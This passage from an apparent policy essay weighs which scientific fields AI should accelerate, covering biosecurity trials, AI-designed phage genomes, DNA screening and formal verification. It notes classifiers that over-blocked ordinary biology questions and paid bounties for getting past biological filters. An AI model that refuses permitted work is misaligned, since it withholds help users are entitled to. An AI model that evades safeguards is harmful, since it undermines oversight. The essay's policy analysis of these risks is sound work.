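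Removing an AI's goals would not reduce spillover much either. A Scientist AI as capable as the leading models could predict which training method would produce a better AI as readily as it could predict which vaccine would work. Bengio and colleagues list research on superintelligent AI among its uses, because they would trust its advice more than an agent's. Their design could make AI research less likely to end in a loss of control, but it might also speed up that research.

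### A comparison that could settle it

A funder could give the same unsolved problems to many research teams with equal budgets. Some teams would use only narrow models, some a general agent, and some an agent that could call narrow models. Others would use a general system that could only estimate probabilities and suggest experiments, which people would carry out. Independent laboratories would then try to reproduce each team's findings.

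If the teams with narrow models produced nearly as many reproducible findings as the teams with agents, funders could speed up much of protective science with little spillover. If only the teams with the probability-estimating system came close to the agent teams, science would need general ability but not an AI that acts. If the agent teams produced far more findings than both, separating scientific ability from agency would look much less feasible, at least for the problems in the trial.

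To measure how much training in one science improves a model's ability at AI research, developers could give a general model extra training on biology alone and test it on both subjects before and after. If its AI research scores rose almost as much as its biology scores, even a programme limited to biological tasks would be speeding up AI. Developers would need to repeat the test with different kinds of training, because practice at planning long experiments may carry over to AI research much more than practice at predicting protein structures.

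## Which scientific fields warrant the closest attention

A funder who prefers narrow models still has to choose which scientific fields to use them in. Four questions help with that choice: how much harm the field could do or prevent, whether it matters which results arrive first, how much protective work also advances dangerous work, and how much of the protective work companies already fund.

Where a danger may arrive before its countermeasure, the four tests fit into a rough formula:

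risk avoided = h × m × (1 − s) × (1 − p)

Here h is the yearly chance of catastrophe while people are exposed, m is the head start, in years, that a project gives the countermeasure, s is spillover, and p is the share of the head start that companies would have provided anyway. If h is 1%, the head start is four months, spillover is 0.1 and companies would have provided half of the head start, the project lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points. With spillover of 0.8, it lowers the risk by only 0.03 points. If the countermeasure was going to arrive first anyway, the project does not lower the risk.

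Nobody knows these values well for any field, but the formula still helps separate fields that need monitoring from those that need funding. If the stakes are large and spillover is high, governments should follow the research closely, though speeding up all of it may not make anyone safer.

### Why biology favours the attacker

An engineered pandemic could kill a large share of humanity, and good vaccines or pathogen sensors could stop one. Creating such a pandemic and defending against it depend on much of the same knowledge. To make a vaccine that lasts, scientists study which parts of a virus antibodies recognise and which mutations would let it escape them. The same facts would help someone trying to defeat the vaccine. Scientists also use reverse genetics, making a virus from its known genetic sequence, to study mutations and produce weakened strains for vaccines. The same method could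 recreate a dangerous virus that no longer circulates.

Defenders then have to get their product to people. A contagious virus copies itself and spreads from person to person, but factories have to make every dose of vaccine and health workers have to deliver it. If cases doubled every four days, they would grow about a thousandfold in 40 days and a millionfold in 80. Even if production began on the day the design was ready, a factory making 250 million doses a year would need more than six months to supply two doses to everyone in Britain.

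Manufacturing capacity is therefore as much a part of defence as research. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) lists the opening of Moderna's mRNA vaccine plant at Harwell among the year's main achievements. Such a plant can switch to a new vaccine without a complete redesign. Cleaner indoor air works even against airborne viruses that nobody has identified yet, and both measures have almost no spillover.

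Narayanan and Kapoor point out that attackers need more than information, and that a mistake could infect them or alert the police. The need for years of training has kept most people from trying, so how much AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on how far it can replace that training.

### Beginners in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked with a harmless virus on tasks that together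 resembled making a virus by reverse genetics. They received goals but no instructions.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people succeeded in either group to rule out an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it.

The trial could have missed a near doubling in beginners' chance of completing all the tasks. Suppose a beginner has a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks, and AI raises this to 50%. The chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 12.5%. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

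Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

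### Beginners at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference to work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

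On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with AI beat the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were holding them back, at least on questions that a computer can mark.

The type of work probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. Progress in AI doesn't explain it, because both studies used models from the same period. Someone can submit a correct written answer without understanding it, but if they handle cells badly, the cells die. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because they needed to see how to do things. The models often suggested the wrong DNA fragments or chemicals, and the beginners could not tell.

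AI may also have helped the novices working at computers mainly by finding the right information. In the one set of problems where it brought no improvement, everyone had received the key scientific paper. People without AI scored 58% on that set and people with it scored 53%, though the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

Neither study measures what a determined group could do with AI in late 2026. The laboratory trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so real attempts are harder than it suggests. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and today's models are more capable. If agents can work with robotic laboratories, a beginner's clumsiness will also matter less.

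### What the developers think

AI companies have become openly worried. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in August that its model Claude Fable 5 "can now outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks" and could provide operational support on others. The company also said it had repeatedly shut down attempts at misuse, including research that could have supported work on biological weapons. OpenAI argued in a June action plan that societies must build resilience faster than AI raises the risk.

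Also in June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* quotes the letter's warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will "meaningfully erode". The signatories have mixed incentives, because warning about how powerful their models are also advertises them, and the law they want would regulate DNA suppliers rather than AI companies.

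Independent checks of AI's chemical and biological risks are only beginning. Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* lists a review by the biosecurity group SecureBio of the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February risk report. SecureBio calls its review the first of its kind. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also listed there, finds that many hurdles to building a bioweapon with AI remain, but one expert in the article expects a much riskier situation within a year unless somebody intervenes.

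### Genomes written by AI

Specialised models may let experts make things that do not exist in nature, which is a different concern from chatbots coaching beginners. A genome language model learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not human cells. This is difficult because a single mutation can stop even a very simple genome from working.

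The team used a well-known phage called ΦX174 as its guide. It built nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Some killed *E. coli* bacteria faster than ΦX174 did, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. Mixtures of the new phages also overcame three strains that resisted ΦX174. A comparable mixture of natural phages could not, according to CAS, a chemistry information service.

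Doctors need new ways to kill resistant bacteria, which contributed to about 4.7 million deaths in 2021. TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026) reports that Radical Numerics, a company founded by members of the Evo team, has given phages designed by its own model to a patient whose *E. coli* infection had resisted antibiotics and every available phage. The model changed only the part of the phage that attaches to bacteria. About 70% of its designs with 11 to 15 changes worked, compared with 5% of random ones. The company has not disclosed whether the patient recovered. Michael Baym, a microbiologist at Harvard, says in The Week's *Scientists have deployed an AI-designed virus* that success would be incredible but that his impulse is "to be skeptical".

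None of this shows that AI can design a virus that infects people. The first designs stayed close to one of the best-understood viruses in biology, and about 94% of them failed. As genomes get longer, the number of designs a laboratory has to build and test rises much faster than the cost of computing, so experiments are the bottleneck here too. But the work does show that a fairly small, specialised model can design a working virus, and rules that apply only to the largest general models would not cover it.

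### Limits on data and access

The Evo team left viruses that cause human disease out of the model's training data. This is a sensible precaution for a project on phages, which loses very little by excluding them. A team designing vaccines would lose much more, because its model needs some data about the virus. The precaution is also voluntary, and anyone with an open model can train it further on other data.

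Companies can also keep dangerous abilities in a model but offer them only to people they have vetted. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme gives selected developers and governments access to its life-sciences model for work on pandemic preparedness. Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists wider access in September. Everyone else gets a model with filters. OpenAI offers $50,000 to vetted testers who can get past its biological filters.

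Filters have often been too weak or too strict. Nearly 90% of the novices who used AI in Zhang and colleagues' study reported no difficulty with safeguards, although some of their questions may not have triggered any. Fable 5 launched with classifiers that blocked many ordinary biology questions, and an update in August cut these false blocks by about 85%.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening applies later, when someone tries to turn a design on a computer into physical material. Companies that make synthetic DNA compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Screening works the same way whether the design came from an AI, a textbook or the customer's own research. Many companies screen voluntarily, but those that don't can charge less.

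The United States issued a stricter DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, laboratories with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, who must use screening software verified by NIST, the government's standards institute. Benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs the software has authorised. Violators can lose their funding for up to five years. The policy does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money.

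The policy is also late. It came out 15 months after its deadline and takes full effect only in October 2027, 26 months after the government's own target date. Better screening software designed by AI would not shorten this delay. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine two pending bills into one law that covers every supplier.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped to pay for Hong and colleagues' trial. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Because this would still leave gaps, bad actors should also be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Monrad and colleagues also want DNA to stay cheap and easy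 to buy for legitimate customers.

AI may make screening harder, because most screening looks for resemblance to known harmful sequences, and a designed protein might do the same harm without much resemblance. In October, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) noted that American rules were about to require suppliers to judge what a sequence does, but guidance on how to do so had not appeared. DeepMind has tested SynthID Bio, a watermark that lets others identify AI-designed proteins. It could help investigators trace proteins made with models that use it, but someone who wanted to avoid detection would use a different model.

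### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain is setting up the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI directly for biodefence. The lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the government's announcement, republished in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. It will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

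The £200 million will come as services rather than cash. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. These will help the lab analyse data and design molecules, but they cannot pay for a clinical trial or a factory. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports another £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, which may help more with the slow stages.

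The lab does well on two of the four tests. Companies have little reason to pay for protection against a pandemic that may never happen, and the lab's spillover into AI should be low if it uses existing models. Its spillover into dangerous biology will depend on which projects it chooses. Early detection has very little spillover, but predicting how viruses might evolve to escape a vaccine could have a lot.

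### What restrictions cost

Restrictions on biology also affect people who mean no harm. In July 2026 the US government banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that institutions with federal life-sciences funding must now assess all their proposed and ongoing research in the field, including work that nobody had thought risky. They must also train researchers every year and examine foreign collaborations more closely.

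The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity guide to the AI Action Plan* makes a similar criticism of tests of AI models. It calls the companies' broad approach costly and warns that testing too broadly could draw attention to minor dangers. It recommends that government testers decide which outcomes would be worst, then test only for the abilities that could lead to them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) supports compulsory DNA screening but lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks.

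People who think restrictions do more harm than good can also point to the laboratory trial, in which unfiltered models helped beginners little, and to Clancy's estimate that the benefits of science outweigh the danger on most forecasts. If AI speeds up medicine but hardly helps terrorists, each blocked question is a small loss to research with no gain in safety.

Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on how long it delays good research. Suppose a rule delays by one month a treatment that would save 120,000 lives a year. The delay would result in 10,000 deaths. If the rule also lowers the chance of a pandemic that would kill 20 million people, it prevents more deaths than it causes, on average, when the reduction is greater than 0.05 percentage points. Someone who believed the pandemic could end humanity would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

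On this comparison, DNA screening looks well worth having. It adds little delay for honest customers, and several of the companies it would regulate support it. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* names Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies among the DNA makers that signed the June letter. Broad filters on general models are harder to defend because they refuse so many ordinary questions, though vetted access can reduce that problem.

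### Mathematics and formal verification

Most new theorems could not hurt anyone. Cryptography is an exception, because a fast way to factor very large numbers would break much of the encryption that protects banks and governments. Mathematics can also protect people through formal verification, which checks software against an exact statement of what it should do.

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia published such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a proof for a program with a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, which helps explain IFP's advice to wait for better AI before verifying all critical software. People would not have to trust the AI, since a simple program can check each proof.

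They would still have to trust the specification. A proof that a program never leaks a password covers only the kinds of leak that people thought to specify. In 2018, researchers revealed that attackers could exploit the way ordinary processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed, which proofs about software generally did not account for.

AI also helps attackers find software flaws, and verified software would have fewer of them, so it matters whether verification comes before the attacks. This work has moderate spillover into other AI capabilities. Checking a proof doesn't help anyone attack a system, but training AI to find proofs probably improves its general reasoning. Chipmakers and cloud companies already pay to verify their most valuable products, but few companies pay to verify widely shared free software or the old systems that run water and power.

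### Materials, energy and weapons physics

In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME, a narrow model, predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and identified about 380,000 as stable. Some might improve batteries or solar cells. Outside chemists who reviewed the list doubted that many of the compounds were both new and useful, and researchers still have to make and test them.

Better energy technology would do a great deal of good, but whether it arrives before or after other technologies rarely determines whether humanity survives. Its benefits build up over decades, and a battery that arrives two years late is still useful. Companies also spend generously on research into materials they can sell. A funder who cares mainly about existential risk can usually leave this work to them.

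The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb has long been obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium, rather than knowing how a bomb works. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from published information, and they produced a credible design. Making the materials, however, takes large plants that inspectors and satellites can usually find. An AI that explained the physics would therefore add little to the risk, but research that made these materials much easier to produce in secret could add a great deal. That small area deserves far more scrutiny than the rest of materials science, and better inspection methods should come first.

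### Neuroscience and digital minds

In October OpenAI and two partners reported that about 2,000 AI agents had analysed data from roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, according to Hindustan Times. They were looking for clues to Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases. Any clue they found would still need years of experiments and trials, and drug companies will pay for the promising ones.

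The larger long-run question is whether people will one day run minds on computers, as in Karnofsky's scenario. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. AI traced most of the connections, but people spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, so at the same rate the corrections would take about 20 million person-years. AI that made fewer mistakes could remove this obstacle. A working simulation would need more than a wiring diagram, though, and nobody has turned even the fly's into a convincing copy of the animal's mind.

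If brain simulations became possible, a company could copy one person a million times. It would then matter a great deal whether people had already decided what rights the copies had and knew how to tell if a digital mind was suffering. Sophisticated AI systems may raise the question of suffering sooner than brain simulations do. There is little commercial research on it, so philanthropy could make a large difference. Research on consciousness has little obvious spillover into AI capabilities, while detailed brain mapping might suggest better AI designs.

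### Forecasting, social science and philosophy

Before the laboratory trial of novices, partners of Hong and colleagues asked biology experts and superforecasters to predict the result. The forecasters expected 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so they overestimated both groups, and the doubling they expected from AI did not occur. Governments have to base rules on forecasts like these, so an AI that forecast better could improve decisions in every other field.

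AI might also help people agree. In 2024 Google DeepMind published tests of an AI mediator that read the opinions of people who disagreed about a political question and wrote a statement they could all accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, but one AI can mediate thousands of discussions at once. A propagandist could use the same skill at finding words people will accept, so spillover is a concern.

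Philosophy has no such result yet, although Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include it among the applications they would speed up. Nobody can score a philosophical answer automatically, and AI research agents have so far done poorly on work that people have to judge. Philosophy also has few customers, whereas banks will pay for forecasts and advertisers will pay for persuasion. Progress may therefore come too late to inform some of the decisions that need it.

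### The fields compared

The table applies the four tests to each field. It includes AI research because that work could speed up all the others.

| Field | Possible harm or protection | Does the order matter? | Spillover from protective work | Do companies pay for the protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Very large | Yes, because defences take so long to deliver | Very low for factories and clean air, high for some work on pathogens | Partly, but little for pandemics that may never happen |
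| Mathematics and formal verification | Large, mainly through software | Yes | Low to moderate | For their own key products, rarely for shared software |
| Materials and energy | Moderate | Seldom | Low | Mostly |
| Weapons-related physics | Very large | Yes, inspection should come first | High for research on producing nuclear materials | No, governments pay |
| Neuroscience and digital minds | Unknown, possibly very large | Yes, for law and ethics | Low for research on consciousness, moderate for brain mapping | For medicines only |
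| Forecasting, social science and philosophy | Large but indirect | Yes, advice has to precede decisions | Moderate, mainly through persuasion | For business forecasts, hardly at all for philosophy |
| AI research | Very large | Yes | High | Heavily for capability, much less for safety |

Every entry in the table is a judgement, though some have better evidence than others. The entry on who pays for AI safety draws on one company's computing figures, and the entry on harm from biology rests on forecasts that disagree widely. Nobody has measured spillover in any of these fields. Even the two studies of novices measured how much a general model helps a beginner, not spillover.

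On these judgements, biology and AI research warrant the closest attention. The harm from a mistake in either could be permanent, and in both the dangerous work could easily advance faster than the protective work. The stakes are equally high in weapons-related physics, but nuclear materials are hard to obtain, which gives governments more time. For a funder spending money now, formal verification and the least risky parts of biological defence look especially promising, because a little money could speed them up without speeding up dangerous work much. Biology's place near the top depends heavily on how much AI can help someone make a pathogen. A good way to measure this would be a larger laboratory trial with 2026 AI models, using a harmless virus and recording how far each participant got.
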